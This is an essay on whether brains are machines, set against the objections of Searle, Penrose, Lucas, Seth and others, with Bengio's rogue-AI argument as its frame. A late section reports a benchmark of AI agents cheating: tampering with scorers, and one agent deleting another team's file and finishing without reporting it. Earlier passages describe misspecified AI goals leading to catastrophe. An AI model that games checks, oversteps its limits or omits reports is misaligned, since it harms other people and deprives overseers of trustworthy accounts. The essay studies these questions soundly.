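# Bengio's premise that the brain is a machine, and the objections from biology and non-computability

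## Bengio's premise and what denying it would take

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that an AI system might come to do catastrophic harm outside human control. His first premise is that the human brain is a kind of machine, made of cells instead of circuits. This is a common reason for thinking that a machine could match human intelligence.

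Two older views seem to oppose the premise. The philosopher John Searle held that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result in logic about the limits of formal proof, that human thought does something no computer can do. How much either view matters to Bengio depends on which of several meanings of "machine" his argument needs.

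### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humans. He then states two hypotheses.

Bengio's Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence in machines is possible because brains are biological machines. He bases this on a consensus among biologists that the brain is a complex machine. He reasons that if people could work out the principles that make human intelligence possible, they should be able to build systems at least as intelligent as humans. He thinks science already has many clues to those principles.

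Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because digital technology has advantages over brains. An AI system can copy itself onto other computers, and the copies can pool what each has learned. It can read the whole internet, whereas a person takes in information at a much lower rate. It can also use far more power. By Bengio's figures, a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 processors of the kind used to train large models draws about a million watts. He grants that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that the AI of 2023 did not have.

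Three claims follow. Claim 1 is that, given both hypotheses, people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) that sets and pursues its own goals. Engineers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success, so only superintelligence is missing, and the hypotheses imply that people could build it. Claim 2 is that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio's example is an AI that people ask to fix climate change and that designs a virus to decimate the human population because they didn't specify clearly enough what counts as harm. Claim 3 combines the first two and says that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

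If Hypothesis 1 were false, Claims 1 and 3 would fail, but Claim 2 would stand, since it only describes what a certain kind of system would be like if one existed. Hypothesis 2 would no longer apply, because it concerns the advantages digital hardware would add to a computer that already had human-level learning abilities. When Bengio turns to Hypothesis 2, he glosses Hypothesis 1 as meaning that "we understand principles" behind human-level learning, which is a much stronger claim than that such learning is possible in a machine. The wording of Claim 3 corrects this by leaving the date of discovery open. Hypothesis 1 is best read as a claim about possibility alone.

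A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio restated the premise in reply to an imagined sceptic who doubts that AI will ever close the gap with human intelligence. He answers that there is a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines, and "no evidence of inherent impossibility" of building machines at least as intelligent as people. This is more cautious than the May version. It no longer mentions any theory of the mind, and the objector now has to give a reason why such machines cannot be built. Bengio adds that an AI would not have to beat humans at everything to be catastrophic, since even a virus could destroy humanity. Superintelligence may therefore not be the only route to catastrophe.

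### Three things "machine" can mean

In the May post, Bengio allows two ways to reject Hypothesis 1. One is to posit "some supernatural ingredient" behind human intelligence. The other is to reject computational functionalism, the view that mental states are determined by the computations a system carries out, whatever it is made of. The second is surprising because Bengio first presented the premise as a report of what biologists think about the brain, and it now rests partly on a contested thesis in the philosophy of mind.

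Bengio's premise that the brain is a machine can mean at least three things. On the physical reading, the brain is a physical system whose parts obey laws. On the simulation reading, a computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour. On the functionalist reading, having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, which the brain does.

The simulation reading uses several terms from computability theory. An algorithm is a step-by-step mechanical procedure for getting from given data to an answer. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program. In an article on his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) explains that modern general-purpose computers are in effect all universal machines. With suitable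 software, any one of them can do the work of any other, which is why people think of hardware as irrelevant.

A system can obey exact laws and still not be computable. Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, illustrates this with Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a general way to tell whether an algebraic equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation. In a toy universe where each successive state depended on the answers to such questions, the future would be mathematically fixed, with nothing random or supernatural involved, but no computer could work it out. Penrose does not suggest that the real universe works this way. The example shows only that the physical reading could be true and the simulation reading false.

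The simulation reading does not establish the functionalist one either. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of Penrose, points out that the planets move in ways a computer can calculate but do not orbit the Sun by performing calculations. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, makes much the same point about baseballs, and adds that simulating an explosion does not make anything explode. Anyone who thinks that simulating a mind, unlike simulating an explosion, produces a mind needs a further argument.

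### How far the consensus reaches

The agreement among biologists that Bengio cites is on the physical reading of his premise. There is good evidence for it, some of it from his opponents. Searle calls the brain "an organic machine". Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, held that a person's joys, sorrows and memories are the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules, and Searle describes the explanatory part of this thesis as standard neurobiological orthodoxy. Penrose likewise takes minds to be features of brain activity, and brains to be part of the physical world. But the agreement is not complete. Searle wrote in 1995 that many working scientists remained dualists, who set the conscious mind apart from the physical world. He named the Nobel laureate neurobiologist John Eccles, who believed that God attaches the soul to the fetus at about three weeks.

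The simulation reading also has wide support, though that support comes from physics. According to *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, a reply to Penrose, mainstream scientific thought holds that the brain processes behind overt behaviour follow the mathematical laws of classical and quantum physics, so a computer without practical limits could simulate them to any desired accuracy. This conclusion depends on the relevant laws being computable, which a biologist's knowledge of neurons does not settle.

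The functionalist reading of Bengio's premise has no consensus behind it, at least where consciousness (subjective experience) is concerned. Bengio has since said so himself in "Illusions of AI consciousness" (*Science*, 2025), where he and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino report that scientists, philosophers and the public are "divided" on whether conscious AI is within reach. The commentary *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* argues that even this understates the disagreement, because the two set functionalism against the view that consciousness is inherently biological and leave out many other theories that bear on AI. The neuroscientist Romain Brette writes on his blog that there is "no consensus whatsoever" among specialists, whose views range from denying that consciousness exists to believing that everything has it. The 2026 book *AI and Consciousness* argues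 that nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious.

Bengio also supports functionalism by calling it the basic hypothesis behind computer science and its notion of universal Turing machines. But universality means only that any universal computer can run the programs of the others. That doesn't establish that a brain is a computer in the relevant sense, or that running a program is enough for a mind. Functionalism also doesn't guarantee that AI of the present kind could be conscious. *Consciousness and AI*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that the computations needed for consciousness might include some, such as analog ones, that conventional hardware cannot perform.

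The definition of functionalism changed between 2023 and 2025. In the May 2023 post, it covers "our intelligence and even our consciousness". In the 2025 *Science* article, it is only the view that consciousness depends on an algorithm's manipulation of information, whether in neurons or silicon. A person can reject the later version and still expect machines to equal humans at every task. The danger in Bengio's argument comes from capability, meaning what a system can achieve judged by its outputs, so the argument never depended on the part of the 2023 definition about consciousness.

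### Whether organisms have parts

Brette has a more basic objection to the word "machine". In *Will AI solve biology?* he argues that biology has its own ways of knowing and that engineers go wrong when they import theirs, partly because organisms lack the kind of parts that machines have. He leaves the explanation of this difference to his book *The Brain, In Theory*, but his example, the Human Brain Project, shows what he means. The project received a billion euros of public money over ten years to measure the brain's components, build a model from the measurements and run experiments on the model. It produced measurements and models, but Brette says none of the models helped anyone understand neurological disease or cognition.

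The complaint somewhat weakens Bengio's inference. He moves from "brains are machines" to "if we could figure out the principles, we could build one". That step is natural for clocks and engines, where an engineer can take out a component, learn what it does and build something else that does the same. If organisms cannot be separated into components this way, calling the brain a machine gives less reason to expect transferable principles. But Brette's point is about method, and it does not show that brains break physical law or that no computer could reproduce what they do. One project's failure is also weak evidence about what is possible in principle. Bengio can also reply that AI researchers need not take the brain apart, provided they find principles that work.

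### Chalmers's version of the argument

A more explicit argument from the same starting point was already in print. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered what he called the emulation argument. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, means by emulation a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and by AI a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The argument has three premises:

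1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that AI will be developed within centuries unless something, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision, stops people from using their capacity to build it.

Chalmers's first premise is only the physical reading. He defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. He says that every other organ appears to be a machine and that the brain is no exception. The second premise is the simulation reading plus a timetable. Chalmers defends it by holding that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. Brette would object to the word "parts" in the definition, but this defence partly avoids his objection, because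 the parts can be particles and nobody has to divide a living brain into functional components. The third premise requires only that a system which reproduces human behaviour counts as intelligent. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of the argument, so he doesn't need functionalism, which Bengio's post invokes at this point.

The argument's opponents deny different premises. According to Chalmers, Lucas denies the first, since he holds that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Penrose denies the second, as does the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that human cognition is not a matter of following rules. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny the third, on the grounds that an emulated brain might have no mind.

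Bengio expects people to build AI by finding the principles of intelligence rather than by copying a brain. Chalmers observes that emulation does not obviously lead beyond the human level, because past a certain point a better copy of a brain is not more intelligent. A learning algorithm, however, can be improved further. Chalmers also takes the possibility of a nonphysical ingredient a little more seriously than Bengio does. He sees little evidence for it but considers the matter not entirely settled, and he notes that people might be able to emulate or create even a nonphysical process. A supernatural ingredient would therefore refute Hypothesis 1 only if engineers could not emulate or create it.

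### Penrose's four viewpoints

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose divided views about minds and computers into four positions, A to D, which distinguish the sides in this debate better than Bengio's two options do.

Viewpoint A, or computational functionalism, is that all thinking is computation and that carrying out the right computations is enough for awareness. Penrose attributes it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Searle attributes a version of it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Bengio's May 2023 post fits this view. Chalmers holds a similar one. Despite some sympathy for dualism, he thinks that a system in our world with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the brain's consciousness.

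According to viewpoint B, a computer can simulate any physical action, including the brain's, but "computational simulation cannot by itself evoke awareness" (as quoted by Maudlin). This is Searle's position. He rejects what he calls Strong AI, the thesis that the mind is just a computer program, but accepts Weak AI, the use of computers to simulate minds the way they simulate the weather.

Penrose himself holds viewpoint C, that the brain's physical action produces awareness and no computer can properly simulate that action. On viewpoint D, awareness cannot be explained in "physical, computational, or any other scientific terms" (from the book, as reproduced by the Gifford Archives). Eccles's belief in a divinely attached soul fits D. Lucas's argument, if it works, excludes A and B but does not by itself decide between C and D. Brette rejects A, but his doubts about brain models are practical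 and leave both B and C open.

Bengio's supernatural ingredient corresponds roughly to viewpoint D. His other option, denying functionalism, covers both B and C, which have very different consequences for him. A defender of B can grant that a computer might do everything a human brain does and deny only that it would experience anything. That person rejects functionalism but can still accept Hypothesis 1, as long as intelligence means capability. Bengio's sentence allows for this if read strictly. On that reading, a critic of Hypothesis 1 has to deny functionalism or appeal to the supernatural, but denying functionalism is not enough to reject the hypothesis.

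Viewpoint C, by contrast, limits what computers can do. According to Maudlin, Penrose holds that no computer-controlled robot could fully simulate a conscious person, and that long enough questioning ought to reveal the robot's lack of consciousness. Even so, C need not rule out Hypothesis 1. Penrose told Times Higher Education, in *The ascendancy of man*, that someone who knew how to harness the right physics could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" device, possibly a non-biological one, though not by computing. If such a device counts as a machine (Penrose himself would rather not use the word), then human-level intelligence in machines is still possible.

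Hypothesis 2 would be weakened more. The advantages it lists belong to digital computers, and the first is that an AI can copy itself and pool what the copies learn. Penrose points out that nobody can copy a quantum state without destroying the information in the original, and he suspects that conscious thought depends on physics where the quantum and classical worlds meet. A device that depended on such states might think as well as a person but be unable to copy itself without destroying the original.

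## Searle's view that programs have no minds and no motives

Searle holds that a computer could simulate everything a brain does and still have no mind (viewpoint B in Penrose's scheme). His best-known argument for this, the Chinese room of 1980, is about minds, not danger. In 2014 he further concluded that computers have no motives of their own and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. This conclusion doesn't follow, even if the Chinese room argument is sound.

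### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used as his example a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could answer such questions in the same way because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the program literally understood the stories and explained how people understand them.

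Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols to one another purely by shape. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that the computer would understand none of the Chinese either. He thinks the same is true of any program, because a person could follow its rules in the same way.

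Searle assumes that the answers coming out of the room are perfect, because he wants to show that a system could behave exactly like someone who understands and still not understand. The thought experiment therefore puts no limit on what a program can do.

### The argument in numbered steps

Searle later restated the argument as a derivation from axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which in substance runs:

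1. Programs are syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics: their states have meaning.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

He then adds another axiom, that brains cause minds. He says it follows trivially that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and running a program would not be enough. Human brains also cannot produce minds solely by running a program.

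The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the Chinese room is usually taken to support. One might object that a running program is more than syntax, since it switches currents and moves motors. Searle answered in 1980 that the same program could run on a different machine that lacks those effects, so the program cannot be what produces them. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the right program is enough on any hardware, but it leaves open whether some particular hardware might itself have the necessary powers.

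### The systems reply and the brain-simulator reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stock of symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for each language, and that the Chinese one does understand. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

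Searle's answer is weaker than he thinks. He argues that the system can't understand Chinese because it is part of a man who doesn't, but what is true of a whole person need not be true of every part. He also says his critics beg the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand. The charge is partly fair, since their main evidence is that the answers are right. But the man's lack of understanding doesn't prove that the system lacks it too.

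The brain-simulator reply supposes a program that copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she answers questions about a story. If the computer and the speaker match synapse for synapse, it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them understands. Searle first remarks that this is an odd reply for supporters of strong AI to make, because he thought their whole idea was that one can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the computer with water pipes whose connections stand for synapses. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but not the brain's "ability to produce intentional states", meaning states that are about something.

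According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland proposed a related setup in 1990 in which many people work in parallel. Each does as small a share of the work as a neuron does, so nobody should expect any one of them to understand the whole. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers following instructions, and thought it obvious that they didn't understand Chinese even collectively. Both sides are relying mostly on intuition at this point. Searle never identifies the causal properties that the pipes lack, so his opponents cannot check whether a computer lacks them too.

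Searle's simulated brain, made of water pipes, is the case closest to Bengio's argument, since it is what Chalmers calls an emulation. Searle accepts that the pipes could give the right answers and denies only that they would understand them.

### Biological naturalism

Searle came to call his view biological naturalism. It holds that the biology of the brain causes minds and that running a program is not enough to produce one. Searle thinks a machine can think, though people sometimes take him to deny it, and he writes that "We are precisely such machines." He would say the same of an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours. Other chemistry might work too, so Martians could have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He says this would have to be settled by experiment, like the question of whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

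Searle grants that a digital computer could think, in the uninteresting sense that a brain, which thinks, also counts as running any number of programs. He denies that anything could think solely because it ran the right program. Some critics said that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers minds require. Searle replied that he had no real objection, except that the critics had given up the original claim of strong AI.

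Searle's quarrel is thus with computational functionalism and not with Hypothesis 1 itself.

### The 2014 review of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of machines more intelligent than people. Searle dismissed the danger in his review of the book, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (*The New York Review of Books*, October 9, 2014). The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, quotes the central passage. Searle grants that for many purposes it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious, so long as it flies the plane or wins at chess. But if people fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, he says, the malice has to be real, and without consciousness it can't be. In his view, computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations, so the idea of their "intentionally setting out on their own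 to destroy us" is unrealistic. He can easily imagine, though, robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill everyone in sight.

Searle also makes a more radical argument in the review. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he separates things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He puts a machine's computation in the second group. As COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his example, a computer can add 2 and 2 and output 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it. In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that all information depends on conscious minds.

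Even if Searle is right, that doesn't make computers safe. An autopilot's outputs may depend on people for their meaning, but they would still move the wings' control surfaces and keep the plane on course if everyone aboard were asleep. Searle's 1980 article describes a robot that has "no intentional states at all", although its program moves its arms and legs.

### Häggström's z-desires

Häggström rejects the Chinese room argument but accepts it here for the sake of discussion. He points out that it applies to the inner experience of having beliefs and desires, not to the outward appearance of having them. Searle admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all of a human brain's outward behaviour. In such a duplicate, some computational structures must play the role that real beliefs and desires play in the brain. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and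 z-desires, with z for "zombie", adapting the terminology of a 1994 paper by Todd Moody.

A person can form new desires, such as that Manchester United win the league or that humanity disappear. A computer duplicate of that person could form the corresponding z-desires, and would act on them as the person would. Häggström says Searle must either accept this or take back his admission that a duplicate is possible. Taking it back would be awkward, because Searle would then need a reason why computers can't match human behaviour. The Chinese room argument can't provide one, since it starts from the assumption that they can.

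Häggström offers chess programs as an example for readers who find brain duplicates too speculative. A typical program scores the positions it might reach using many numerical settings, which it adjusts by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the settings that win. It may come to give a high score to positions with both rooks on the c-file and certain arrangements of pawns. It then tends to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. The program has a z-desire to win and has formed a further z-desire about rooks. Even if these aren't real desires, the program would still beat its opponent.

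Häggström applies this to Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose makers want it to produce as many paperclips as possible. Once superintelligent, the machine works out that people will try to stop it from turning the Milky Way into paperclips, so it forms a desire to wipe them out. On Searle's view this can't happen, because the machine would have only z-desires and z-understanding. Häggström replies that the prefix is "utterly inconsequential". If a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks unsupervised, he sees no reason why a far more capable machine couldn't form one about humanity.

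This reply seems to me decisive against Searle's argument, though it establishes less than that a robot uprising is likely.

The chess program got its overall goal from people and worked out only the means, and it acts only on a chessboard. The paperclip machine and the AI in Bengio's climate example also get their goals from people. A machine like these can be dangerous without malice or an ultimate goal of its own choosing if its goal is badly specified and it is capable enough to pursue it. Whether anyone will build such a machine is a separate question.

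Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, reached a similar verdict within weeks of the review. Searle had remarked that if the inner processes of an artificial brain are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. This is a little unfair, since Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and good behaviour alone wouldn't show that someone had built one. But Hibbard is right about the danger. He notes that Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, and nobody thought the cars had to be malicious to hurt people. He also lists ways a superintelligent machine could go wrong without malice. It might delude itself about what it observes, or modify the people whose approval it works for. People competing with one another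 might also use such machines carelessly.

### Cheating by current AI agents

Tests of current systems give some evidence about unwanted goal pursuit. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and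 finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

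These tests count actions, so they can't show whether an agent wanted anything in Searle's sense, and they don't clearly show z-desires either. An agent that deletes another team's file may be pursuing free space regardless of the consequences, or it may have failed to check who was using the file. Cheating on a task is also very different from trying to destroy humanity. Still, all these agents are programs running on digital computers, and the worst cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best. A developer who wants to explain that difference will learn more from studying how the models were trained than from asking whether they are conscious.

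### Where consciousness still matters

Searle's distinction does matter for responsibility. If computers have no real intentions, blaming them for harm makes little sense, and the blame belongs with the people who build and use them. Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises the review as holding that computers, like fires and nuclear reactions, endanger people only when people misuse them. But "misuse" is too narrow, because a reactor can melt down while its operators are trying to run it safely. They may then be responsible for carelessness without having meant any harm.

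Consciousness also bears on whether a system has moral status, that is, whether its interests count for their own sake. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a 2025 Berggruen Prize, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that conscious machines could suffer and might deserve rights. People might then be unable to turn them off "even if they act against our interests". He sees a similar risk in machines that only seem conscious, because people might grant them rights they don't need. So whatever a machine's abilities, people could mistreat it if they wrongly deny that it is conscious, or make it harder to control if they wrongly believe that it is.

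### Seth's case for living bodies

Seth's revived version of biological naturalism holds that properties of life are necessary for consciousness, though perhaps not sufficient. Searle required only the right causal powers and left open which materials might have them.

Seth argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clear division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire in order to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon part that replaced such a neuron perfectly would need a metabolism too. This counts against a popular thought experiment in which surgeons swap neurons for chips one by one and the mind carries on unchanged. Seth also argues that many systems do their work without computing anything. The governor of a steam engine has two weighted balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve. This regulates the engine's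 speed without calculating it.

Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and corrects its predictions. The brain's primary function, he says, is to keep the body alive, so its most basic predictions concern things like heart rate and blood oxygen. On this view, emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, are how we experience this regulation. The drive to stay alive extends to the metabolism of each cell, and Seth suspects that the process can't be separated from its living material. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, that his view is a minority one, and that some kind of artificial consciousness remains possible.

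Seth doesn't conclude that AI will be less capable. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he distinguishes it from consciousness as doing from being. He writes that AI systems are arguably intelligent already and "will surely get smarter still". He suggests in passing that processes beyond standard computation may matter for aspects of cognition other than consciousness. But he grants that computers can simulate continuous and random processes, and he never names a task that they will be unable to do.

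In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) examine what evidence could support views like Searle's. They divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, yet only the brain would be conscious. They argue that no experiment could support this, because experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people report or do. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does the same processing. If Type A is right, the patient might lose consciousness but would still behave as before and report being conscious, so no experiment could detect the loss.

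Searle's water pipes look like a case of Type A. In 1980, when critics asked how he knew that other people had minds, Searle replied that his question was what a mind is, not how to detect one. He could give the same reply here. That reply is reasonable, and Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true, but it leaves his view without scientific support. The view also doesn't limit what a machine can do, because a machine that processes information exactly as a brain does will behave as the brain does.

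According to Type B views, biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that machines cannot carry out. This claim can be tested, but its defenders have to show both that a feature is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any feature meets both conditions. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Others point out that a digital computer can't exactly follow a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow large, but computers still capture how hurricanes form and move even though the weather is chaotic.

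Of the two, only Type B could limit what machines can do, and only if the missing processing were necessary for some task. The fact that a brain uses biology for a task doesn't show that the task requires it. Brains rely on biological features to add whole numbers, as Klatzmann and Doerig observe, but calculators add them without any.

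## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not computers

In 1961 Lucas published an argument, later revived by Penrose, that for any computer there is a truth of arithmetic that a human mind can recognise but the computer cannot prove. If that is right, no computer could fully emulate a human mathematician, whereas Searle's argument allows that a computer could do everything a brain does. According to *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019), most philosophers and logicians find the Lucas-Penrose argument unconvincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

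### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine could check. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if something is true of zero, and whenever it is true of a number it is also true of the next, then it is true of every number. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

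Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) states that for any consistent formal system containing Peano arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and proof, so that a claim about what a system can prove becomes a claim about numbers. For a given system S, he then constructed a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of S, which in effect states that S cannot prove G.

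Suppose S proved G. Some number would then code the proof. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, and S can prove the results of routine calculations, so S would also prove that this number codes a proof of G. But G states that no number codes a proof of G, so S would have proved a contradiction. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that G amounts to an ordinary mathematical claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions. Stronger systems can prove it. Gödel's second theorem shows that S, if consistent, also cannot prove its own consistency.

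### Lucas's challenge to each machine

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, begins by describing machines as formal systems. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of the resulting system. A machine that models a mind must be able to do arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

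Lucas compares this to a game in which the mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, moves first. The mechanist proposes a definite machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the axioms, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist might instead build in a procedure that adds Gödel sentences endlessly. But the procedure is a finite rule, so the machine that contains it still corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence.

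Alan Turing objected in 1950 that a person who answers a question a machine cannot has beaten only that machine, and that other machines could answer it. Lucas accepts this, and grants that machines outdo minds in some respects and that the question they fail on is trivial. He claims only that no single machine can do everything a mind can. He also allows that a very complex artefact might come to have a mind of its own, but he would then no longer call it a machine, because nobody could work out the limits of its abilities from its parts.

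### A worked example

A machine that proves exactly the theorems of PA cannot prove PA's Gödel sentence, G₀, but it can prove "if PA is consistent, then G₀". The reasoning from the consistency of S to the truth of G uses only arithmetic once numbers stand for formulas, and PA can reproduce every step. A person therefore gets further than the machine only by adding the claim that PA is consistent.

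People have good grounds for adding the premise that PA is consistent. The axioms of PA seem plainly true of the whole numbers, and Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle from outside it. But a machine can use the same premise. Let PA₁ be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PA₁ proves G₀ in one further step. A machine can also do without that exact axiom, since, as Cheng notes, second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, proves PA's consistency from its own axioms.

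PA₁ has a Gödel sentence too, G₁. PA₁ cannot prove G₁, but it can prove "if PA₁ is consistent, then G₁". To claim G₁, a person has to know that PA₁ is consistent. This takes slightly more than knowing that PA is consistent, because PA cannot prove "if PA is consistent, then PA₁ is consistent". Someone who believes that PA is sound can claim G₁ and continue in the same way, since adding a true axiom to a sound system leaves it sound. At every step, the person's only advantage over the system is a belief about its reliability.

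That belief is easy to justify for PA, but it may be very hard to justify for a machine as complicated as a brain. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory devised by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Logicians can write an arithmetical sentence expressing NF's consistency in a few lines, but when Krajewski wrote, they did not know whether that sentence was true, and understanding Gödel's proof did not help them find out.

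### Putnam on consistency

When Lucas first put the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Putnam objected that a person can know that a machine's Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the machine is consistent. If the person is that machine, Gödel's second theorem seems to rule out knowing this.

Lucas (2003) gives two replies in *The Gödelian Argument*, the text of a 1996 talk. One is that the second theorem only prevents a system from proving its own consistency, and people can argue from outside the system, as Gentzen did to prove Peano arithmetic (PA) consistent. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* questions whether people can step outside themselves as they can step outside PA.

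Lucas's other reply is to require the mechanist to vouch that the proposed machine is consistent. An inconsistent machine is no model of a mind, because it would prove everything, including that 0 = 1. If the mechanist vouches for the machine, Lucas knows that its Gödel sentence is true and that the machine cannot prove it. This shifts the problem of establishing consistency to the mechanist, who may sincerely propose a machine without knowing whether it is consistent. Krajewski points out that no algorithm can sort consistent machines from inconsistent ones, so a mechanist who could always vouch correctly would already have non-computable powers. And if the mechanist does happen to know that the machine is consistent, a machine given the same assurance could draw the same conclusion as Lucas.

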